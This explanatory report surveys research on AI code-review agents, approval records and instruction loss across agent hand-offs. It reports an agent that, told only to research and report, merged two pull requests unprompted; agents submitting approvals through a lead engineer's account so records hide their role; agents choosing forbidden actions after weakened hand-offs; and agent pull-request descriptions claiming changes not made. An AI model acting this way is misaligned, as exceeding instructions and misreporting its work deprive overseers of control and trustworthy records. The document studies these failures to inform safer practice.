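Another way to judge review agents is by whether developers act on their comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) collected 54,713 comments by three agents in 341 Python projects. Developers had marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

These numbers do not mean that Copilot was best at finding bugs. Only 18% of its resolved comments were about code that did the wrong thing, compared with about 88% for Cursor and Codex. Many of Copilot's other resolved comments were about documentation or a different way to write the code, and a developer can accept a suggested wording in seconds. Marking a comment as resolved also does not prove that anyone fixed anything.

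Some unresolved comments were also useful. The researchers read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them, developers accepted the agent's point, and in another 112, they explained that the code was intentional. They rejected 67 comments as incorrect, including one that suggested a grammar correction to a message that was already right.

Agents can also change how much people write. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects. Reviews that an agent started were faster than human-only reviews in two of the three groups of projects. In most of these reviews, the agent summarized the change and a person replied with one short comment. In one case, the person could not reproduce the bug but called the change "very reasonable", and the project merged it.

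The faster reviews did not score better on quality. Zhong and colleagues counted warning signs in the review process, such as long delays, very large changes, and one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. Reviews involving AI had more warning signs, mainly because of the last one. Any project that sets up an agent to review everything will automatically show that sign, so the result is weak evidence that agents miss more bugs.

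### Tests on known bugs

Yang and colleagues measured bug detection directly with CRBugBench, a test that uses 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the merge, and developers found the other half afterwards. For each bug, an agent reviewed the pull request that introduced it, without being told that there was a bug. Three language models then judged whether any of the agent's top five findings described the known bug.

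| Model | Bugs that reviewers had caught | Bugs found after the merge | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

The best result rose by 24 points in the five months between the releases of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5 in July. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took ten minutes. For a team that already has human reviewers, the middle column matters most because it shows how often an agent would have caught a bug that people missed. Adding Opus 5 to the original reviewers would have raised the share of bugs caught from 50% to 82%.

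The agents did worse on 800 bugs from two large company codebases, where detection fell by up to 25.5%. In the open-source projects, 46% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 23% in the company code. Finding the rest required knowledge of the wider project or a test run. The mistake in the invented inactive-accounts example would also be hard to catch, because a reviewer couldn't tell from the changed lines that some customers never log in.

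When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Across six leading models, they opened that file in 96% of reviews and commented on it in 80%, but identified the bug in only 56%.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reported much lower numbers. The best systems found about a third of 174 known bugs. They used older models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which worked from the changed lines, whereas the agents in CRBugBench explored the project. The commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the bugs, although the models judging its comments rated 78% of them useful. A team that relied on developers' opinions of the comments could therefore think highly of a reviewer that misses most bugs.

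### When the agent has to give a verdict

CRBugBench does not count false alarms. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per change and got full credit if the known bug was among its top five, whether or not the others were real problems. That is a fair test of an agent that helps a human reviewer, who can dismiss the bad suggestions. An agent that approves changes by itself also has to decide which of its findings are right, which the benchmark does not test.

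In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested how well ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, review coding agents' work. They took 1,090 faulty solutions that agents had submitted as finished and paired each with a correct solution by the same model to the same task. The reviewing models had to accept or reject each solution without knowing which model wrote it. Hidden tests had already established which solutions were correct.

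The models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven were lenient, accepting 77% to 95% of the faulty solutions, and the other three were strict, rejecting 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No model told the faulty solution from the correct one in more than 19% of the pairs.

In Cuadron and Gupta's results, no model's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for faulty code than for correct code. A strict review agent that rejects half of all correct changes would therefore reject at most 65% of faulty ones. If it reviewed 100 changes, ten of them faulty, it would reject 45 correct changes and at most six or seven faulty ones. Only about one rejection in eight would be justified, which would soon give a developer good reason to stop looking into them.

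These faults were probably harder to catch than average, because the coding agents had usually run their own tests before submitting. They are still the right faults to measure for a pipeline, because earlier checks missed them.

### When the reviewer rewrites the code

Some pipelines let the reviewer change the code itself, so it can also add faults. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's, and returned a final program. The reviewer could not run the code.

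| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 faulty programs. Claude had only ten faulty programs of its own, but they were harder for either model to fix, and each model fixed only three of them. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's 106 working programs, in one case by replacing a working method with one that failed.

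The instructions may have encouraged this, because the reviewer had to return a program every time and could not just approve. A reviewer that only comments cannot break anything directly, but a mistaken comment can have the same effect if the coding agent keeps revising until the reviewer approves, as in the OpenAI pipeline described earlier.

### Correlated errors

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents write more code than people can properly check, and that "an independent agent" should review it instead. People would step in only when an agent was uncertain or a change was especially risky. How well this would work depends on whether the second agent really is independent of the first.

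Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But if the same faults tend to fool both of them, their errors are correlated, and more faults get through. When each reviewer misses a share *m* of the faults and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

A correlation of 0 means the reviewers' misses are independent, and a correlation of 1 means they always miss the same faults. If each reviewer misses 30% of faults (*m* = 0.3) and the correlation *ρ* is 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5% of faults, more than twice the 9% expected if their misses were independent.

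| Correlation | Faults that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.25% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 24.75% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

The second reviewer catches 70% of all faults in every row. What changes is how much it adds to the first.

On CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those they had missed, which implies a correlation of about 0.17 between the agent's misses and the reviewers'. The agent was therefore a fairly independent check on the human reviewers, at least for bugs that somebody eventually found. The estimate can't include undiscovered bugs, which may be the ones that people and agents both tend to miss.

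Agents seem to be much less independent of each other. Yang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-5.6 Sol review the same change, and another agent merged their findings into one list. This raised the share of bugs caught from 57.3% to 60.8%. Three different models from OpenAI and Anthropic caught 59.8%, so variety did not help. Each setup cost about three and a half times as much as a single review.

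If three reviewers of this ability had missed bugs independently, at least one would have caught about 92% of the bugs. Part of the shortfall may come from the agent that merged the lists, since it could have dropped correct findings or ranked them too low. But the models also made the same mistakes. In one task, every model accepted code whose behavior contradicted both a comment in the code and the pull request's description.

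Studies outside programming also find that language models make similar mistakes:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%.
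- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to be more alike in their errors, even when different companies had made them.

None of these numbers should be used in the formula above. Forecasting errors vary in size, while a reviewer either catches a fault or misses it. The majority vote may also have done badly partly because weaker models outvoted the best one. The last result is more worrying for code review. Better models should miss fewer faults, but if their remaining mistakes become more alike, a second model will catch a smaller share of the faults the first one missed.

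### Do models go easy on their own work?

A model might also miss its own mistakes because it rates its own work too highly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten leading models on tasks that included judging whether code was correct and whether to approve a pull request. Models often rated an action more favourably when an earlier turn in the conversation presented it as their own. The effect was strongest for actions they had just generated, and small or absent for actions by other models or people.

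Some models also favour their own work when nobody tells them whose it is. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this on a programming benchmark, especially when the model recognised the work as its own. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared models' judgements of text with people's and found that most models favoured responses from their own model family.

A model's bias towards its own code may partly be a preference for a certain style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own code to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and even DeepSeek also preferred Claude's code, about 64% of the time. Claude strongly favoured code with written documentation, which its own code often had. After the researchers removed such differences in style, no model showed a statistically clear preference for its own code. But the models were choosing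 between two programs, and a reviewer that prefers one style can still notice a bug in code written that way.

Self-review can still be worthwhile. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 faulty programs. The reviewer saw each program as a submitted solution, with no sign of who had written it. Teams can hide authorship in the same way by starting each review in a new conversation. This should reduce the leniency that *Self-Attribution Bias* measured, but a model that misunderstood the task may misunderstand it again.

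## What does an approval record show when agents act through people's accounts?

When a review agent approves a pull request through a developer's account, the project's history records an approval by that developer. The entry looks the same as one the developer submitted personally, even if the developer never looked at the pull request.

### The two-person rule

Many software teams require someone other than the author to approve a change before it enters the main branch, the copy of the code used for releases. A second person may notice a mistake the author missed, and the rule makes it harder for anyone to add harmful code alone. Teams therefore treat an approval from a second account as evidence that two people accepted the change.

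At its highest level, SLSA's *Source*, an industry standard for protecting code from tampering, requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised, and the author can be one of the two. The approval must cover the final version, so anything the author adds during the review needs approval too. Organisations may exempt a trusted bot such as Dependabot.

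GitHub applies the rule against self-approval to accounts. A team can require a set number of approvals, and according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors cannot approve their own pull requests. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes two optional settings that close gaps in this rule. One discards an approval if the code changes afterwards. The other requires someone other than the person who made the latest addition to approve it, so a reviewer cannot add code to a colleague's pull request and then approve it alone.

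These settings protect a project only if different accounts belong to different people. SLSA tells teams to make sure nobody controls several accounts with review rights, because an attacker could open a pull request from one and approve it from another. The opposite problem can arise when a person and many agents share one account.

### Seventy-one approvals at Bashi AI

Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, makes software that helps credit funds analyse borrowers' financial documents. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protected those documents, so the company began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. Part of the audit covers how a company controls changes to its software. SOC 2 does not require a second person to approve changes, but Bashi AI chose to offer such approvals as its evidence.

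In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined how reliable that evidence was. Manji, the company's technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account. Some sessions wrote code, one reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another handled merging. The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and 657 of them showed signs of an agent's involvement.

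The company enforced its approval rule unevenly at first, and some changes reached the main branch without prior approval. The rule stayed in force from 3 October until the study ended, and in that time the team merged 263 pull requests into the main branch, not counting those from dependency bots. Each had a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's, both for the exact version merged.

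| Account that gave the approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The technical lead's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| The technical lead's, with an agent submitting the approval | An engineer's | 71 |

In the last group of 71 cases, no other valid approval existed, and in 57 of them the change also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on it. For those 57, GitHub's record shows one colleague approving another's work, but an agent had worked on the change and another had submitted the approval. When University of Cambridge developers had one bot approve another's updates, the record named the bot that gave the approval.

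### What the records and transcripts could establish

GitHub records which account approved a change, which version it approved and when. To find out more, Manji searched the session transcripts that Claude Code saves on the user's computer for about 30 days. Manji looked for commands that approved or merged pull requests and matched them to GitHub's records by time. A hand check of 30 matches found one error.

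Between 28 September and 16 October, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests from colleagues, and the transcripts show that an agent submitted the approval in every case. The agent usually ran a script that approved only if all the automated checks had passed. But the transcripts could not fill every gap in GitHub's records:

| Step | What the sources established | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
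| Writing the change | Often, that an agent had worked on it | How much the agent wrote |
| Reviewing it | That an agent had reviewed it | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | Nothing | Whether Manji or an agent decided |
| Submitting the approval | The account and the agent session | – |
| Merging it | The account and usually the session or script | Who gave the instruction |

A command in a transcript shows that an agent submitted an approval, but not who made the decision. Manji sometimes decided to accept a change and had an agent pass the decision on, and at other times left the decision to an agent with instructions to look for faults. Both led to the same approval on GitHub, and Manji kept no note of which was which. Anywhere from zero to all 71 of those changes could therefore have been accepted without a person making the decision.

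The other 192 approvals may not have been purely human either, since Manji did not have transcripts from the engineers' computers. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings and decides what to post. The two engineers rated their agreement with two statements out of 5. They gave 3 and 4 for reading and understanding every changed line, and 2 and 3 for being able to tell whether a colleague or a colleague's agent had prepared a pull request.

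Some of these reviews were clearly useful. In one, an engineer ran a test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed the automated checks "by luck". Others took almost no work. GitHub discarded 106 approvals between 28 September and 16 October because the pull request had changed, and in 29 cases the only change was bringing in the latest version of the main branch. The same engineer said that approving again after such an update, when the proposed change was still the same, took "close to zero effort". A count of approvals gives both kinds of review equal weight.

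Manji ran the agents, manages the two engineers who answered the questions, and wrote the paper with Claude's help, so an outside check would be valuable. But the main finding is unflattering to Manji, and most of it comes from GitHub's records. A bigger limitation is that the paper covers one small company over a few weeks, and nobody knows how common the practice is elsewhere.

By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes were in the version customers use. Manji expects an auditor to assume that the technical lead personally approved those changes, and plans to disclose how agents submitted the approvals.

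### Conditions and instructions that nothing enforced

On 16 October, one of the engineers approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", which was that the team first fix a problem that could let a bad figure pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, because a condition written in a review doesn't affect whether the approval counts. Both changes were then merged through the lead's account without the fix. For one of them, the engineer later opened a separate pull request to add the fix.

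The engineer had noticed the problem and written it down, but the warning was lost between review and merging. GitHub lets a reviewer request changes instead of approving, which blocks the merge, and Manji now recommends doing this whenever approval depends on further work.

Written instructions to agents could fail in the same way. On 19 August, an agent received a research task with instructions to report its findings and take no action. It merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Manji learned of this from a routine query, not from the agent's report. The approval rule now stops an agent from merging unapproved changes into the main branch, but an agent with access to the lead's account could still merge approved changes against its instructions.

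After mistakes like this, the team wrote rules for later agents to read. Of 45 such corrections between 21 September and 8 October, three were backed by a technical mechanism and seven were partly backed by one. The other 35 were only text, so they depended on a later agent receiving the file and following it. A language model helped sort the corrections, and nobody independently repeated the sorting.

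### Who starts and who approves in public projects

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, looked for agents among both the starters and the approvers of 29,585 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, most of them from mid-2025. They treated the account behind the first recorded code change as the starter and the account that merged the pull request as the approver.

Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests associated with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people started at least 95.6% of those associated with Codex and Claude Code. This is probably partly because the tools differ in whose account they use. People's accounts made almost all the merges. Automated accounts made only 54 (0.24%), and a person had reviewed 33 of those changes first. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person might have turned on automatic merging for them.

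Chung and Hassan conclude that authority over merging stayed almost entirely with people, but they warn that the logs show who carried out a merge, not who decided on it. The Bashi AI case suggests this warning matters more than the 54 merges. Between 28 September and 16 October, the lead's account made 317 merges there, and agents had issued the command or set up an automatic merge for at least 286 of them. Chung and Hassan's method would have counted all of these as merges by a person. Low counts of agent approvals in public data are therefore weak evidence that people make the decisions.

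### Is the person who launched the agent a second reader?

Even when a person has definitely read the code, it can be unclear whether the review was independent. Suppose a developer asks an agent to write a change, reads the result and merges it. The developer is a second reader if the agent counts as the author, but is checking their own work if the agent counts as a tool.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, show how much depends on this choice. Most of their paper develops a theory of code review from blog posts and forum threads, but they also collected the pull requests of 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. For each project, they calculated who had taken part in the discussion of its merged pull requests, and then averaged across projects:

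| People who took part | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author or the person who launched the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent is treated as the author, the last three rows count as independent review, so 65.5% of agents' pull requests had it, compared with 48.0% of people's. If the agent is treated as a tool, only the last two rows count, and the figure for agents falls to 25.4%. The same data can therefore support either the claim that agents have made independent review more common or the claim that they have made it much rarer.

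The time trend is also mixed. The share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, whereas Yu and colleagues found that scrutiny by individual reviewers declined. But Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the apparent growth in independent review to more pull requests getting some review, rather than to more people joining in.

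The better way of counting depends on what the second reader is for. In the invented example of the inactive accounts, an engineer who had asked an agent to delete accounts with no login for 12 months would be a real second reader for slips in the agent's code. They would be much less likely to question the 12-month rule, because they chose it. Their review also wouldn't protect the company if they were dishonest, since they could ask an agent for harmful code and then approve it.

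Teams also use review to spread knowledge of the code. If only the person who asked for a change reads it, nobody else learns how it works. So the person who launched the agent should not count as the second person for most purposes of the two-person rule.

### GitHub's rules on agents' approvals

GitHub takes the same position on pull requests by its own coding agent. Its *Review output from Copilot* states that if a project requires approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count, and someone else has to approve it.

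GitHub is more flexible about agents that review. Copilot's reviews are comments by default and do not count as approvals. Administrators can now let its approvals count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026). They can limit this to certain files, such as documentation, and GitHub discards Copilot's approval if the code changes afterwards. The feature is still in public preview.

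| Who approves | Does it count as a required approval? |
|---|---|
| The account that opened the pull request | No |
| The person who asked Copilot to write the change | No |
| Copilot, as reviewer | Only if an administrator allows it |
| Another person with permission to change the code | Yes |
| An agent using that other person's account | Yes |

A team that lets Copilot approve changes has chosen to accept an agent's judgement, which may be reasonable for low-risk files if the agent is accurate enough. The record shows that Copilot gave the approval. In the last row of the table, the team may not have chosen to accept an agent's judgement, and the record doesn't show that an agent was involved.

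### Giving agents their own accounts

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only people's approvals. Separate accounts are not enough by themselves, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also lets an account submit reviews. A team can make sure a person approves each change by listing people as the owners of each part of the code and requiring an owner's approval.

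Since February, GitHub has also let projects require approval from a named team for changes to particular files, such as two reviews from the security team for changes to the login system (*Required reviewer rule is now generally available*, 2026). Charlie Labs, which makes a coding agent, advises its customers to use this feature to require approval from a team of "trusted" humans.

But these rules still depend on which account gives approval. If Bashi AI had required approval from a team that included its technical lead, an agent using the lead's account could have satisfied the rule. To prevent this, agents would have to lose access to people's accounts. Manji also wants only people to be able to change the approval settings. A written note of who decided would help only if the agent could not write it.

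Separate accounts can also make it easier for one person to get around the rule. Someone who controls an agent could have it open a pull request from its account and then approve the change from their own. GitHub prevents this for Copilot by ignoring the requester's approval. For bot accounts in general, SLSA suggests either barring them from contributing and reviewing or requiring more human reviews.

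A visible agent account may also affect how projects treat the work. *Merged, Not Measured* compared performance-related pull requests within the same projects and found that someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. Projects merged about 95% of the approved pull requests from each group. Among those without approval, 61% of people's were merged, usually by their own authors, compared with only 12% of agents'. In the crewAI project, the same code deletion went through under a human author but stalled under a bot account. Some developers may therefore prefer to submit an agent's work under their own names.

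The change would also take more of reviewers' time. Bashi AI's lead would have had to give those 71 approvals personally, about five a day, and could still have clicked through them without reading the code. Three days after the study ended, the agents were still using the lead's account. Manji planned to give them their own accounts before the audit.

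## How does an instruction change on its way to becoming an action?

The person or agent who approves a pull request usually compares it with a written issue, which may already differ from the original request. In the invented example of the inactive accounts, the planning agent made the mistake when it wrote the issue. Suppose the manager's full message was: "Please remove inactive accounts, so that we stop paying to store data nobody uses. A year is probably long enough. Check with support before touching paying customers."

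| Step | Result | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Delete accounts with no login for 12 months | The purpose, the doubt about the year and the check with support disappear. Logins become the test of activity, and "remove" becomes "delete". |
| Code | Delete an account if its last login is over 12 months old or missing | An account with no recorded login now counts as inactive. |
| Pull request description | "Removes inactive accounts" | The login rule disappears. |
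| Approval | "Approved" | Nothing shows who chose the login rule. |

Knowing the purpose of the instruction would have helped with cases the manager had not thought of. For example, an account that connects every few minutes plainly holds data that somebody uses. The check with support limited what the agents could do on their own authority, and support staff might have recognised some of the customers. The word "probably" was a reason to ask about the year before deleting anything. Without a source for the login rule, a later reader would assume that the manager had chosen it.

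Each step still looks right beside the one before it. The description even returns to the manager's own words, so a manager who read it would find exactly what they had asked for. Checks that each compare two neighbouring steps can all pass while the small differences add up. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) makes the general point that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

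### Counting the misunderstandings

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of agents working together in seven frameworks and sorted the failures by type. About 44% concerned task specification or system design, 32% were misunderstandings between agents, and 24% came from weak verification. Besides faulty instructions, the first group includes agents that repeat steps or don't recognise that they have finished. The percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't measure how often an instruction goes wrong.

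Some checks were too shallow to reveal a misunderstanding. One chess program passed its checks although it did not follow the rules of chess. Results improved when the researchers added a check against the user's overall goal.

The models in the study included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama, all far weaker than current ones, but more recent systems still drop details. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models build AI agents, a lead agent passes written instructions to a coding agent. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the lead agent had the name of the field that held an attached file but never passed that name on. Most of these cases were in a compliance-review task, where the affected builds averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44. The lead agent had guidance to "include relevant context" but had to work out for itself what was relevant.

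*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one mistake. Failed and successful debates differed most in how often the group held on to a wrong understanding of the problem, which happened in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting the agents look up source documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. The study covered debates rather than pipelines and used mostly small models, but the result suggests that access to the original material may help more than another agent's opinion.

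### When "must" becomes "maybe"

An instruction can also become less binding as agents pass it on, even if they still mention every topic in it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to send a summary to an outside firm before a deadline. A reviewing agent notices that the security team has not approved this and that nobody may send the summary until it does. The next agent mentions the missing approval in its hand-off but describes it as a formality. The last agent, which sees the hand-off but not the full policy, acknowledges the missing approval and tries to send the summary anyway.

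Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 trials of this kind with six model configurations. The reviewing agent had identified the obstacle correctly in all of them, so any loss came afterwards. The researchers varied how the requirement reached the last agent:

| How the requirement reached the last agent | Weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened in a format that kept its main parts | 27.8% | 0% |
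| Worked into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Left for the next agent to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortened repeatedly | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Repeated shortening damaged the most hand-offs, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to the forbidden action about twice as often as repeated shortening did. The amount of information lost in a hand-off is therefore a poor guide to the harm it will cause.

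The researchers designed the hand-offs to put pressure on the requirement and had the last agent treat a mere caveat as no reason to stop, so these percentages do not estimate how often this happens at work. The trials are better evidence of which words matter. In a separate test, they took 64 hand-offs, most of them damaged, and ran each one twice. The last agent chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When the researchers restored the full requirement, including the instruction to stop, the missing approval, who could give it and a safe alternative, the rate fell to zero. When they restored everything except the instruction to stop, it was 7.0%.

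Prompting the last agent to check for authorisation worked almost as well, cutting forbidden actions to 1.6%. But the prompt did not fix the hand-off, so another agent that read it later without such a prompt could make the same mistake.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

The pull request's description is usually the last text before a merge. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 agent pull requests from AIDev on how well the description matched the code. The score compared the description's length with the size of the change, the kinds of files it mentioned with those the agent had edited, and its wording with the type of task.

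By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch. The true rate is uncertain. In a hand-labelled sample, the method caught only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were not clear mismatches. It would also miss subtle mismatches, such as the difference between "inactive" and "no login". Among 432 pull requests with partial or complete mismatches, the most common problem (45.4%) was a description of changes that the agent had not made. In another 22.0%, the description left out significant changes.

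Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the others. Accepted pull requests with a serious mismatch took 55.8 hours on average to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. Both differences remained after the researchers accounted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

That does not mean reviewers usually caught a misleading description. Copilot opened 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Many were probably unfinished attempts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". The gap in acceptance was smaller for Codex, at 62.5% compared with 87.2%. In all, projects merged 115 of the 406.

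An inaccurate description does the most damage when the reviewer skims, because someone who reads only the description can't see that the code does something else.

A skimming reviewer also needs a specific description. "Removes inactive accounts" would alert nobody, but an engineer who knew about the customers with automated access might notice the problem in "Deletes accounts with no login in 12 months, including those that have never logged in". The earlier calculation about scrutiny assumed that a quick glance catches nothing, but a glance at a description this specific could sometimes catch the problem.

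### Relay experiments

Several researchers have passed a text through language models repeatedly to see what survives. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, started with a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the article and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. A fresh session then received only the resulting message and the same instruction, and so on for 100 passes. Across 100 such chains, an average of 8.8 of the article's 26 facts survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 passes.

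The city's name always survived, but half of the hedges and people's claims, such as a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", were gone after one pass. The limits and doubts in an instruction are more like these details than like a city's name, so they may be lost first. However, the instruction to share the important parts encouraged shortening, and the article shrank to about 50 words. A request to pass everything on would presumably have preserved more.

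In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed ten versions of a text that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 passes, all ten expressed similar, moderate confidence, so a reader could tell very little from the final wording about how sure the original writer had been. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that added confidence because its later stages settled on a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

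People then read either the originals or the relayed texts. Those who read the original article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read the relayed one. Readers noticed that the relayed article contained less information. But a separate group found the relayed versions of a text about artificial sweeteners more credible than the originals.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested repeated editing instead of retelling. They gave 19 models documents from 52 fields of work and asked for pairs of opposite edits, such as splitting a ledger into one file per type of expense and then merging the files again. A perfect model would end up with the original document. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. The exception was Python code, which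 17 of the 19 models kept practically intact. In a software pipeline, the plain-language issues and summaries may therefore be more fragile than the code.

The damage slowed as the edits went on. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preserved 96.8% of the content over the first two edits. At that rate, about 72% would have remained after 20 edits, but 80.9% did. The news article also lost most of its facts early, so a pipeline with only a few hand-offs can still lose a lot of information.

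Relays can also introduce new claims. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a story about a lorry driver's fine for an accident became a story about a car that received compensation. The texts changed much less when the other language was French, and tighter instructions also reduced the distortion.

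### Do people pass instructions on more faithfully?

People also lose meaning in hand-offs. Ghafouri and Ferrara cite decades of research in which people who retold information simplified it, dropped its uncertainty and lost track of its source. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not pass their own texts through chains of people, so their experiments cannot show whether people or models lose more meaning.

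Studies that directly compare how agents and people describe code changes have mixed results. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions resembled the changed code slightly more than people's did (0.83 versus 0.78 on one measure of similarity). *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better at describing the individual commits in a pull request, while people were better at summarising the whole. Neither comparison covers the earlier hand-off from a request to an issue.

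Agents may therefore be no worse than people at writing things down, but a person often has other ways to recover the meaning. An engineer at the online service might remember last year's complaint from a customer with automated access, whereas an agent in a new session has only what its instructions and tools provide. Splitting the work among agents can also add hand-offs. An engineer who reads the manager's message and writes the program alone does not have to turn the request into an issue for someone else.

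### Passing on the original request

Suppose each summary keeps 90% of the conditions in the text it summarises. If every agent summarises the previous summary, about 59% (0.9⁵) of the original conditions remain after five steps. If every agent summarises the original instead, the fifth summary still has 90%.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested this remedy on chains of agents that passed on rules they had worked out for themselves. All six models lost information. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries, and that loss disappeared when each agent wrote its summary from the original record.

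However, *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a trade-off in how much agents pass on: a summary can leave out something important, but a long record can make later mistakes more likely. In *RobotUse* (2026), a system for controlling robots, a main agent that received short reports from other agents completed 45.0% of its tasks. A single agent that carried the full history completed 40.8% and processed 4.9 times as much text. *Handoff Debt* (2026) gave agents coding tasks that another agent had left unfinished. In one set of 75 runs, the second agent solved 48.0% of the tasks with only the code, 53.3% with summary notes as well, and 56.0% with the complete record, a difference of two runs between the notes and the complete record.

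The original request is usually much shorter than the full history. The manager's message is only three sentences, so every agent could receive it along with the latest summary. The review agent could then compare the code with the manager's message as well as the issue. It could find that the program never checks with support, and it might question whether a login is the right test of activity. It might still miss that some customers never log in, because the message did not mention them.

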